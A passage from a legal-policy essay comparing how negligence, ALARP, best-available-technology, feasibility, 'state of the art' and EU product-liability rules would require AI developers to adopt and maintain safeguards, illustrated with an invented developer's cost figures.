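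New technology can raise this standard without any change in the law. When a control becomes cheaper, its cost may no longer be grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduces, and HSE expects firms to review from time to time what has become available. HSE also warns that a universal practice is not necessarily a good one, as Judge Hand did in the case of the tugs without radios.

But HSE lists the idea that ALARP means continually raising standards as a common fallacy. The best control on the market may still cost too much for what it achieves. Another fallacy is that a high standard becomes compulsory once a few employers adopt it. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. A firm that has voluntarily gone beyond the legal minimum may return to it. And if new evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than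 people thought, HSE should accept weaker controls.

So the British standard does not rise automatically when one leading firm adopts a stricter measure. If the same test applied to AI, a laboratory that adopted an unusually strict safeguard would not oblige its competitors to follow, and it could later drop the safeguard if its remaining measures still met the test. Developers would then have one less reason to avoid being the first to adopt a safeguard. But regulators would have to evaluate new techniques quickly to keep the recognised standard up to date.

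Some industries subject to the test find it too open-ended. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, reported that many stakeholders wanted regulators to rethink how they apply ALARP. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to projects. The taskforce recommended that ministers issue statutory directions to regulators on how to interpret ALARP, as Out-Law News reported. The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations on 13 March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), and ONR (2026) welcomed the decision.

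### Should an industry's wealth decide?

In *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010), the American law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object to regulating up to the limit of feasibility, arguing that it produces both too much regulation and too little. In a profitable industry, an agency that must tighten a limit until firms start to close will go well past the point where another dollar spent on protection yields a dollar of benefit. In an industry with thin margins, it will have to stop early, even if a modest expense would save many lives.

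Suppose a control would cost a rich chemical industry $200 million per life saved, which it could easily afford. A similar control would cost a struggling foundry industry $1 million per life saved but would close most of the foundries. If the agency has established a significant risk in both industries, a pure feasibility rule makes it require the first control and forbids it to require the second. The difference depends on what each industry can afford, not on the danger to workers. Masur and Posner also see no reason to treat plant closures as a cost that overrides all others. Losing a job is a serious harm, but an agency can estimate it and weigh it with the other costs.

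David Driesen, another law professor, defends feasibility rules in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011) by looking at who bears each loss. A worker who gets cancer suffers a devastating harm, whereas the cost of preventing it usually spreads thinly over many customers and shareholders. He thinks this justifies requiring more protection than a comparison of total costs and benefits would support. Mass closures, however, concentrate a severe loss on the people who lose their jobs, so the law has a reason not to require protection that would cause such closures. Driesen also doubts that cost-benefit analysis can be as precise as its supporters want, since agencies often cannot quantify the harms they regulate.

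Masur and Posner's example of the rich industry raises a real problem, but the benzene ruling reduces it by keeping OSHA from regulating trivial risks. Their point about poor industries is harder to answer. Driesen can explain why the law should hesitate to close the foundries, but the workers who stay exposed also suffer a concentrated and devastating loss.

A feasibility rule for AI would require a great deal of the largest developers, which can raise many billions of dollars, and Driesen's reason for stopping at closures would protect relatively few employees. But the economic test would be awkward to apply. OSHA usually treats costs as no threat to an industry if they are below 1 percent of its revenue and 10 percent of its profits. A developer with enormous funding but no profits would fail the profit part of this test, even if it could easily pay. The regulator would also have to decide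 whether small developers belong to the same industry as the largest ones. If they do, a safeguard that only the largest could afford might threaten the industry's "competitive structure".

### Bringing the British test to frontier AI

In Britain, HSE applies existing health and safety law to AI at work, so an employer who lets an AI system control machinery has to reduce the resulting risks as far as is reasonably practicable. That duty falls mainly on the business using the system, not on the company that trained the underlying model.

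Other proposals would place a similar duty on developers. The first draft of the EU's AI Act required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino called that criterion unworkable and preferred amendments from the European Parliament that introduced reasonableness and allowed developers to consider costs and benefits. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues propose that developers of the most advanced models write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British operators of hazardous plants use safety cases to show that their risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

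The operator of a chemical plant can usually support a safety case with records of how often valves fail and tanks leak. HSE has also published rough boundaries for tolerable risk. It generally regards a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in a thousand as about the most that any substantial group of workers should face. An AI developer has no comparable record for, say, the chance that its next model will help someone build a biological weapon.

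Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung ran into this problem in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They think the most principled way to make decisions would be to state directly how much risk is too much, but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. For now, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, such as a certain level of skill at writing malicious software, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Evaluations can show whether a model has reached such a threshold, but they can't show how much harm a further safeguard would prevent, which is needed to apply the gross disproportion test.

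HSE tells firms with uncertain figures to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. For AI it often will, because risk estimates can differ so much. Even applying the tenfold bias toward safety that nuclear inspectors allowed for high public risks may then not settle whether an expensive safeguard is required.

When nobody knows the size of a risk, the burden of proof decides the outcome, and the American and British rules place that burden on different parties. Under the benzene ruling, a regulator could not require a safeguard without first showing a significant risk. Under *Edwards*, a developer would have to adopt the safeguard unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a legislature borrowed either rule for AI, its choice of who bears the burden might therefore matter more than the wording of the cost test.

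Where the potential consequences are high, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives more weight to sound engineering practice than to arguments about the probability of failure, so it can manage without good figures. This works for pressure vessels because engineers agree on how to build them. AI developers have few agreed methods yet, so an inspector would often have no recognised practice to apply. For a new technology without one, HSE's guidance is to compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, which requires the missing estimate.

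The comparison is still useful for cheap precautions. If a filter costs very little and has been shown to block most dangerous requests, omitting it is unreasonable on any plausible estimate of the risk. The estimate matters much more for expensive measures, such as delaying a release by six months or withholding a model from the public.

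## How would each test treat the same new safeguard?

The tests disagree most about safeguards that cost roughly as much as the harm they prevent. The example below illustrates this with an invented company, safeguard and figures.

Heron is one of five similar AI developers, each with $1 billion in yearly revenue and $100 million in yearly profit. Its chatbot has a 1.0% chance each year of helping someone attack hospital computers and cause a $1 billion loss. A new safeguard would cut that chance to 0.7% and cost $4 million a year. Expected harm would fall by $3 million a year, from $10 million to $7 million. One rival already uses the safeguard.

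Three changes then occur in turn, and each one lasts. First, the safeguard's cost falls to $2 million. Next, Heron releases a new generation of models, whose users often get around the safeguard, so it cuts the yearly chance only from 1.0% to 0.9% and prevents $1 million of expected harm. Finally, the safeguard starts blocking useful work worth $2 million a year.

| | At first | Cheaper | Less effective | Blocks useful work |
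|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $4m | $2m | $2m | $2m, plus $2m of lost work |
| Expected harm prevented | $3m | $3m | $1m | $1m |
| Marginal Hand test | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reasonably practicable, with a factor of three | Required | Required | Required | Depends on who bears the loss |
| Best available technology | Required if one user is enough | Same | Required until the next review | Required until the next review |
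| Feasibility rule | Required if the risk is significant | Same | Required until the agency revises it | Required until the agency revises it |
| "State of the art" clause | Depends on proof and the weight given to cost | More likely required | Less likely required | Less likely required |

### The starting position

Under the marginal Hand test, Heron may omit the safeguard because its $4 million cost exceeds the $3 million of expected harm it would prevent. The full $10 million of expected harm is the wrong figure to compare with the cost, because $7 million of it would remain even with the safeguard.

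Weil objects in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that a careful defendant pays nothing for that remaining risk. If the chatbot earns Heron $8 million a year, negligence law lets Heron keep selling it, even though the expected harm to other people is $10 million. Strict liability would give Heron a reason to withdraw the chatbot. It wouldn't make Heron buy the safeguard, which would cost $4 million and save only $3 million in damages.

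The "reasonably practicable" test needs a disproportion factor. With an illustrative factor of three, Heron must buy the safeguard unless it costs more than $9 million. Any factor above about 1.33 would also require Heron to buy it.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. HSE multiplies this by ten because the consequences are severe, and concludes that the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. Heron faces a bill in the millions because its yearly chance of disaster is a thousand times higher. An error in that probability would greatly change the answer.

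HSE also allows for error. If the figures could be wrong by a factor of three, and the firm has not already used cautious ones, HSE does not consider a cost below three times the limit a convincing reason to refuse a safeguard. Heron's cost would then have to exceed $27 million. The Hand test has no such margin. If the safeguard actually cuts the chance to 0.5% instead of 0.7%, it prevents $5 million of harm and Heron was careless to go without it.

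Heron would struggle to produce any of these percentages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI organisations rely on "marginal risk", the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and choose different baselines. Heron might get $3 million if it counted all the attacks its own chatbot would no longer assist, but much less if it left out attackers who would switch to another company's chatbot.

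A large enough loss can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity of the harm appear infinite. The Hand formula would then require any safeguard that helped at all, whatever its price. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests that the British "as low as reasonably practicable" test eases the problem. But that test also multiplies probability by loss, so it can help only where inspectors rely on good practice instead of the calculation. Best-available-technology (BAT) and feasibility rules give a finite answer because they limit spending to what the industry can afford.

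Under a BAT rule, Heron must match the safeguard's performance if one user is enough to make the technique "available" and the industry can afford it. One user may well be enough under the American water rules. Cost would be no obstacle, since the safeguard would take only 0.4% of each developer's revenue. In *Texas Oil & Gas Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ban on discharging waste water from most coastal oil and gas wells. EPA had found that the industry could afford the ban even on assumptions under which up to four firms might fail.

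The formula for hazardous air pollutants would be less strict for existing models. One developer at 0.7% and four at 1.0% average 0.94%, which Heron could reach with a much weaker safeguard. Heron's next model, however, would have to match the rival's 0.7%.

A feasibility rule requires the safeguard if the risk is significant, since $4 million is well below the 1% of revenue and 10% of profits that usually satisfy OSHA. But significance is hard to judge here, because OSHA measures the risk to each exposed worker. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit upheld a stricter limit on silica dust. OSHA had estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old general limit would kill 85 of every 1,000 workers through silicosis or another non-cancerous lung disease. That is far above the benzene ruling's guide figure of one in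 a thousand.

Suppose the attack on the hospitals would kill 60 people in a country of 300 million. Over 45 years, a 1% yearly chance gives 27 expected deaths, or about one for every 11 million people. Measured per person, the risk might well be too small to regulate. A legislature that borrowed this test for AI would have to count total harm to society, and the rest of the example assumes it does.

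Heron would then have to spend $4 million to prevent $3 million of harm, which is the sort of overregulation Masur and Posner object to.

The outcome is least certain under a "state of the art" clause. The rival's experience may be enough to put the safeguard on the middle rung of the Kalkar ladder, but one user is probably too few under the AI Act's "generally acknowledged" wording. If the clause also requires Heron to consider cost, as the GDPR does, there is no fixed ratio for deciding whether $4 million is too much.

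### The safeguard becomes cheaper

The Hand test requires the safeguard once its cost falls to $2 million. Nobody has to announce this, so Heron has to notice the lower price itself. A victim might still lose in court, because the safeguard prevents only three in ten of these attacks, and that statistic alone would not show that it would probably have prevented the attack that harmed the victim.

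The other tests may already have required the safeguard before its price fell, but the lower price can still matter when Heron has a choice of safeguards. Suppose a simpler filter costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack to 0.75%. The Hand test favours the filter, because the better safeguard would cost another $1.9 million and prevent only another $500,000 of harm. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, then expect the one that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. The better safeguard passes easily because its $2 million cost is far below $9 million, so Heron couldn't choose the cheaper filter.

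If a regulator had earlier rejected the safeguard as unaffordable, a lower price would not change the requirement until the regulator reviewed its decision. EPA set basic-tier limits for coastal oil and gas wells in 1979. Congress required BAT limits from 1989, but EPA did not complete them until December 1996. The Fifth Circuit explains that even then, new limits bind a plant only once they are in its permit, and a permit can last five years.

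### The safeguard becomes less effective

Once the safeguard prevents only $1 million of harm, the Hand test no longer requires Heron to spend $2 million on it. The British test still requires the spending if the factor is three, because the limit is now $3 million. If the factor were two, the cost would be exactly at the limit.

The reason for the change may also matter. If the new models were safer, and the safeguard reduced the yearly chance from 0.3% to 0.2%, it would still prevent $1 million of harm. But a smaller risk also calls for a smaller factor, and with a factor of 1.5, Heron could stop using the safeguard.

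Dropping the safeguard is harder if HSE has recognised it as good practice. Under HSE's checklist, a firm can use a cost-benefit analysis to reject good practice only if it has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* states that recognised good practice has no legal force of its own and that the courts have the final say. Heron might therefore be legally free to drop the safeguard even though its inspector still expected it.

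A BAT rule continues to bind Heron until the regulator reviews it. Because these rules normally set a level of performance, Heron could break the rule even if it keeps the safeguard running. If the regulator had required a 30% cut in the chance of an attack, Heron would now fall short, because the safeguard delivers only 10%. It would have to find something better or get an exception. Factories do not have this problem because pollutants don't adapt to scrubbers the way attackers adapt to safeguards.

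Under the feasibility rule, the risk is still close to 1% and the cost is still affordable, so the requirement stands until the agency changes it. OSHA can modify or revoke its standards, but it can be slow to do so. According to the D.C. Circuit, OSHA set its silica limits in 1971, concluded in the 1990s that it needed a new rule, and issued one in 2016.

A "state of the art" clause can stop requiring the safeguard without being amended, once specialists recognise that users can easily bypass it. But if a harmonised standard still lists the safeguard, Heron may keep it just to retain the presumption of conformity.

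### The safeguard blocks useful work

The lost work doesn't change the result of the Hand test at this stage, because the safeguard already costs more than it saves. Earlier, when the safeguard cost $2 million and prevented $3 million of harm, another $2 million of lost work for users would have raised the total cost to society to $4 million, more than the benefit. But Pandya (2025), in *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, defines the cost of a precaution as what the defendant pays or incurs, so Heron would still have had to use the safeguard.

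Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, argues that this is a flaw in the conventional test. In his example, a bus driver can slow down at a personal cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and delaying them costs patients $480. Slowing down therefore costs $530, but a court that ignores the patients will find the driver negligent for not doing it. Perry thinks courts should count such losses if they are reasonably foreseeable. AI developers could often use that argument, since a filter strict enough to stop most attackers may also block students and security researchers.

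Under the British test, it matters who loses the $2 million. HSE counts a firm's own continuing production losses and ONR counts its lost profit, but neither counts costs that fall on other people. If customers leave and Heron loses $2 million in profit, its total cost rises to $4 million. That is above the $3 million limit, so Heron can drop the safeguard. If customers stay and bear the loss, Heron's cost remains $2 million and it has to keep the safeguard.

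HSE does adjust for a precaution that moves the same danger onto someone else. If a fan protects workers by blowing fumes out of a factory, HSE subtracts the added risk to the public from the fan's benefit. Suppose Heron's safeguard stops hospital technicians from finding holes in their own security, and attackers then exploit those holes. The harm from the extra attacks would be subtracted from the $1 million of harm prevented. If the attacks cost $2 million, the safeguard would cause more harm than it prevented.

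A regulator setting BAT limits could also take the lost work into account. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to consider some side effects, such as energy use, and any other factors EPA thinks appropriate. But EPA does this when it sets or revises a limit, so Heron would have to wait. The feasibility rule would probably not change, because even if Heron bears the whole loss, its cost only returns to the original $4 million, which the industry can afford.

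How quickly Heron's obligations change depends largely on who updates the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Role of cost | Who updates it | Speed | Can it fall? | Risk of freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (marginal Hand test) | Weighed against the extra harm prevented | Courts, after harm occurs | Immediate in principle, but a ruling can take years | Yes, when costs or risks change | Low, though industry custom can slow change |
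| "State of the art" clause | Ranges from almost none to one factor among several | The developer, subject to regulators and courts | Follows the technique's progress from research to accepted use | Yes, when a technique loses recognition | Low, unless a technical standard fixes the method |
| Best available technology | The industry must be able to bear it | The regulator | Often eight years or more, plus time to comply | Yes, if the regulator revises the limit | High |
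| Feasibility rule | Limits the duty only when it threatens the industry | The agency, after showing a significant risk | Years, sometimes decades | Yes, if the agency revises the standard | High |
| Reasonably practicable | Excuses the firm only if grossly disproportionate | The firm, subject to regulators and courts | Immediate in principle, slower for recognised good practice | Yes, if the remaining controls still meet the test | Moderate, because recognised good practice can become outdated |

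## Do new techniques bind systems already released?

Heron could add or drop its safeguard at any time because it ran the chatbot on its own computers. A truck maker can't do that with trucks it has sold, and neither can an AI developer that lets the public download its model.

Suppose Heron designs and trains a model in January, releases it in June, and a user does serious harm with it in December. If researchers published a better training method the previous autumn, Heron could have used it from the start. If they published it in March, Heron would have had to retrain the model or delay the release. If they published it in September, the method can affect Heron's liability only if Heron had a legal duty to do something about a model already in use. Courts have traditionally focused on the release date, but software has made that harder to justify.

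### Judging a product by its release date

American courts generally judge a product's design by what its maker could have known and done when it sold the product. A maker can't guard against undiscovered dangers or fit a device that hasn't been invented. It also can't raise the price of products it has already sold to pay for later claims. The date of sale matters more than the date of design, because a maker that learns of a better method before release can still change the product or hold it back.

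Courts have disagreed about whether to judge products with hindsight, mainly in strict liability cases. Strict liability is not supposed to depend on how careful the maker was, so some courts concluded that the maker's ignorance was irrelevant too. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let asbestos companies argue that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. It thought companies should bear the cost of the harm their products do, and that juries would struggle to work out what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Two years later, in a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the same court largely retreated to considering what was knowable at the time of sale, but made the manufacturer prove what that was. Most American courts now reject hindsight as well.

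Even *Beshada* concerned hindsight about a danger. Blaming a company for lacking a safeguard that somebody invented after the sale would go considerably further.

Since a 1985 directive, European law has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Under the "development-risk defence", a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a small firm can't defend itself by saying it never read the research.

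The defence covers undiscoverable defects, which are different from unfixable ones. In 2001 an English judge applied the 1985 rules to claims by patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period it had no test to identify which. The judge held that the defence didn't cover a known risk, even an unavoidable one. On that reading, the defence would be little use to AI developers against claims over jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Developers know that jailbreaks exist, even if they can't predict the next one. Later English judges, however, have been readier to consider whether anyone could have avoided a risk.

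### Products that stay under the maker's control

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. National laws must implement it by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Article 4 counts software as a product, which, according to the preamble, includes AI systems people use over the internet. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, though courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

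The Directive covers injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand would therefore be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost a customer's money.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a conventional product, the court considers when it went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the court instead considers when the product left its control (Article 7(2)(e)). Control includes the ability to supply software updates (Article 4(5)). Heron controls its hosted chatbot for as long as the company runs it, so the safety that people are entitled to expect may rise during that time.

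Article 11 gives manufacturers a defence if the defect probably arose after release, but Article 11(2) removes it if the cause was within the manufacturer's control and was either software or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". The development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) also extends beyond release, because it refers to knowledge at release "or during the period" of control. A manufacturer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date. The preamble doesn't settle the point, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another mentions both that period and release.

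These provisions don't make every improvement compulsory. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better product or an update is already available or becomes available later. The 1985 directive gave manufacturers this protection only when the better product appeared later. The European Parliament and Council give consumer choice and innovation as reasons for the new rule. They also state that the Directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates, although a manufacturer that withholds a necessary one may be liable for the resulting harm.

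If a rival releases a chatbot that makes half as many medical errors as Heron's, that alone doesn't make Heron's defective. But suppose researchers publish a phrase that makes Heron's chatbot recommend lethal doses, and Heron leaves the fault in place for three months although a simple filter would fix it. A patient injured in the third month could argue that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and Heron couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody knew the phrase when the chatbot was released. The rival's product could still be evidence of what was achievable, since Article 7(3) only stops a court from relying on it alone.

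Regulation can strengthen such a claim. If a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a developer that falls behind the "generally acknowledged state of the art" might face this presumption as well as a fine.

Liability normally ends ten years after release, partly because safety standards rise as science progresses. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and according to the preamble, a major software update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. National governments can also keep existing exceptions to the development-risk defence, and Article 18 lets them add new ones for specific types of product if they are proportionate and in the public interest.

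The Directive leaves open what should happen when an AI system causes financial loss or discrimination. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims outside product liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

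### Warnings and recalls in the United States

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. A reasonable seller would warn them if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, and the risk is serious enough to justify the expense. The seller must also be able to identify the people at risk, assume they are unaware of it, and reach them with a warning they could act on. Some states recognize a narrower duty, or none if the product was not defective when sold.

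Warning owners that a product is dangerous is different from telling them that a safer one exists. In *Kozlowski v. John E. Smith's Sons* (1979), where an industrial sausage-stuffing machine had killed a worker, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a jury consider whether the manufacturer should have told existing owners about a safety valve that it now fitted as standard. But the court declined to require every manufacturer to send such notices year after year, and contrasted sausage machines, which have few buyers, with household goods such as fans and lawn mowers. An AI developer may have millions of customers, but it usually has an account and an email address for each of them, so it can notify them cheaply.

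The duty to recall is much narrower. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller volunteers to recall it and does so carelessly. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), a case about a machine that bends sheet metal, the Michigan Supreme Court refused to recognise a general duty to recall or repair old products. It feared that manufacturers would be less willing to develop better designs if each one exposed them to lawsuits over their earlier products. California, where many AI developers are based, is more open to such claims, and its standard jury instructions cover negligent failure to recall or retrofit.

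These rules assume that finding, collecting and repairing old products is expensive. A developer can repair a hosted model without asking its users to do anything, so a court might reasonably treat a missing filter as carelessness in running a current service, without considering the law on recalls.

EU regulation also imposes some duties after release. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report any security weakness that attackers are actively exploiting. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available.

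### Can a later improvement prove earlier fault?

Suppose Heron's chatbot helps a criminal in December and Heron adds a filter in January. The victim wants to show the jury the filter as proof that Heron could and should have acted sooner. In American federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* prevents this. A plaintiff can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a later step that would have made the injury less likely.

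The official note to the rule gives two reasons for it. The first is that an improvement is weak evidence of fault, because a careful company may also learn from an accident nobody could have expected. The second and more important reason, according to the note, is that companies might hesitate to make their products safer if doing so helped the people suing them. Without the rule, Heron's lawyers might advise it not to change the chatbot until the case was over, while other people remained at risk.

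The protection has limits. If Heron told the jury that a filter was impossible, the victim could cite the January filter to show that one was feasible. Texas limits the protection further. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to prove the defect existed, so a company there has to consider that a candid warning may later be used against it.

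Since a 1997 amendment, the federal rule has excluded evidence only of safety measures that a company takes after the injury in question. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407* traces that change to the ambiguity of the earlier phrase "an event". According to notes published by the Minnesota Legislature, that state's rule likewise does not exclude design changes made after a customer bought the product but before the accident. If Heron adds a filter to its newest model in October but not to an older one, someone whom the older model harms in December can tell the jury about the filter, so a company that improves one product has a reason to improve the others quickly.

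Developers also adjust their safeguards constantly, often without knowing that anyone has been hurt. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, examines whether Rule 407 should protect a defendant in that position. The Arizona Supreme Court decided in 2010 that it could, because a defendant may fear claims from people it hasn't yet heard of.

Courts have long disagreed about whether the rule's policy makes sense for mass-produced goods. Before 1997, federal appeals courts were split over whether to apply it in product liability cases, as Stephenson recounts in *Alone and Out of Excuses*. California's Supreme Court had refused to apply the state's version to strict liability in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and invite many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of the improvement from a jury.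 That argument is persuasive for a serious, well-publicised fault, but weaker for minor improvements that a developer might postpone without attracting much notice.

By contrast, Article 7(2)(g) of the new European Directive requires courts to consider a manufacturer's own safety interventions, such as recalls, when deciding whether a product was defective. The preamble adds only that such an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

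### The nuclear backfit rule

A regulator that can order changes to existing installations has to decide which improvements are worth the disruption. American nuclear regulators have faced this problem for more than fifty years. The D.C. Circuit recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987) that a 1970 rule responded to the "continual development of new or improved features" for safety. The rule let regulators order a plant that already had a permit to add such a feature, a change known as a backfit, if it provided substantial additional protection that public safety required.

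By the 1980s the procedure had become disorderly. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) needed to define backfitting more precisely and should require utilities to follow new staff positions only if a designated official imposed them after a documented analysis. The NRC adopted a stricter rule in 1985, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down in the 1987 case because it allowed the agency to consider cost even when deciding what counted as adequate protection. The NRC issued a replacement in 1988, which was substantially the rule still in force a decade later, according to NRC (1998).

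Under the current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.109 Backfitting*, the NRC must order any change necessary for adequate protection of the public, whatever it costs. For any other change, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. This analysis accounts for lost operating time, the plant's age and design, and the possibility that added complexity will create new dangers. The NRC can also skip the analysis if a plant is violating its existing obligations or if the agency is redefining how much protection is adequate.

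In a rough review of a rule on "station blackout", the loss of a plant's alternating-current power, NRC (1997) estimated that costs and benefits were about equal on average. Plants had spent an estimated average of slightly less than $5,000 for each person-rem of radiation exposure they prevented (one rem, a unit of dose, received by one person), and the NRC valued that benefit at slightly more than $5,000. A few plants had spent far more than the rest.

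After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the NRC used different legal grounds to require similar equipment. An NRC table shows that the agency ordered more reliable containment vents in 2012 as a matter of adequate protection. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work during a severe accident, and justified those as a substantial improvement worth the cost. For instruments to monitor pools of spent fuel, it made an administrative exemption from the backfit rule. Regulators therefore have a good deal of discretion over what counts as "adequate" rather than "better" protection.

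The Trump administration wants to limit changes further. One proposal the NRC issued on 1 July 2026 would no longer let the agency order changes to a certified design to increase standardisation, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The NRC chairman hoped to have a final rule ready for the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

### Exemptions that keep old plants running

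Air pollution law has often exempted existing plants. In 1970 the US Congress required new plants to meet strict emission standards but generally applied them to old plants only after a modification that increased pollution. Adding controls to an existing boiler costs more than designing them into a new one, and lawmakers expected the old plants to retire eventually. But the exemption gave owners a reason to keep those plants running, as Ackerman and Stewart complained.

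Owners and regulators then argued about what counted as a modification. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes in its coal-fired units so that the units would last longer and could run more hours a day. The company said it needed no new permits because the units emitted no more pollution per hour. In 2007 the US Supreme Court allowed the government to apply a test based on annual emissions instead, which rise if a plant runs longer.

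The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. Article 111 generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by a set deadline instead. A company that sells recruitment software might therefore avoid a useful redesign that would bring the whole system under the new rules. By contrast, the Act's grace period for older general-purpose models ends on a fixed date, so it doesn't reward developers for keeping those models indefinitely.

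### Hosted models, retraining and released weights

A developer can add a filter to a hosted model in a day, so the model's release date is a poor reason to excuse the developer from using one. The developer still needs time to test the change, because a new filter may block legitimate work or break software that customers have built on the model. The backfit rule considers added complexity, which would be useful here too. But adding a filter to an existing model usually costs about as much as adding it to a new one, whereas rebuilding part of a reactor costs far more than changing the design before construction.

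Developers can apply some techniques only during training. Removing dangerous material from the training data, for example, means training the model again, which can take months. Suppose this would cost $50 million and prevent $20 million of expected harm a year, but the developer plans to retire the model in six months. Retraining would prevent at most $10 million of harm, so a regulator following the backfit rule would not require retraining the old model but could require the method for the next one. If the old model fell below adequate protection, however, the developer could not use cost as an excuse, and would have to restrict or withdraw the model if retraining would take too long.

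AI developers replace their leading models much faster than utilities replace power stations, so exempting existing models would usually do less damage than exempting existing power stations. The exemption could still encourage a developer to keep an old model on sale, or to present a new model as an update to an old one. A fixed expiry date for the exemption would limit both.

Open-weight models are harder to fix. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can copy and run them. Developers can release a corrected version and warn users about the old one, but they cannot delete the copies users already have, and people who want to misuse the model have a reason to keep theirs.

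Under the new European Directive, such a developer might still have "control" because it can supply an update. But the preamble excludes liability for missing updates where installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, so publishing the update might be enough. Article 2 also exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If another company substantially modifies the weights on its own initiative and puts the result on the market, Article 8 makes that company liable as a manufacturer.

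A duty to keep improving released systems would therefore burden developers who host their models more than those who publish the weights, even though hosted models are easier to correct. Negligence law can partly offset this by demanding more care before an irreversible release. Suppose a $10 million test before release would reveal a hidden flaw that causes $1 million of expected harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and would otherwise notice and fix the flaw within three months, the test prevents at most $3 million of harm and isn't worth its cost. If people will use the published weights for three years, the same test prevents $36 million of harm, and a developer that skips it is careless.

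## Are AI safety techniques solid enough to be legal benchmarks?

The examples so far assumed how much harm a safeguard or test would prevent. A court or regulator would have to establish this, and for AI the evidence is uneven. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, describe an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. Some techniques are much closer than others to being ones a law could fairly require.

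### What a technique needs first

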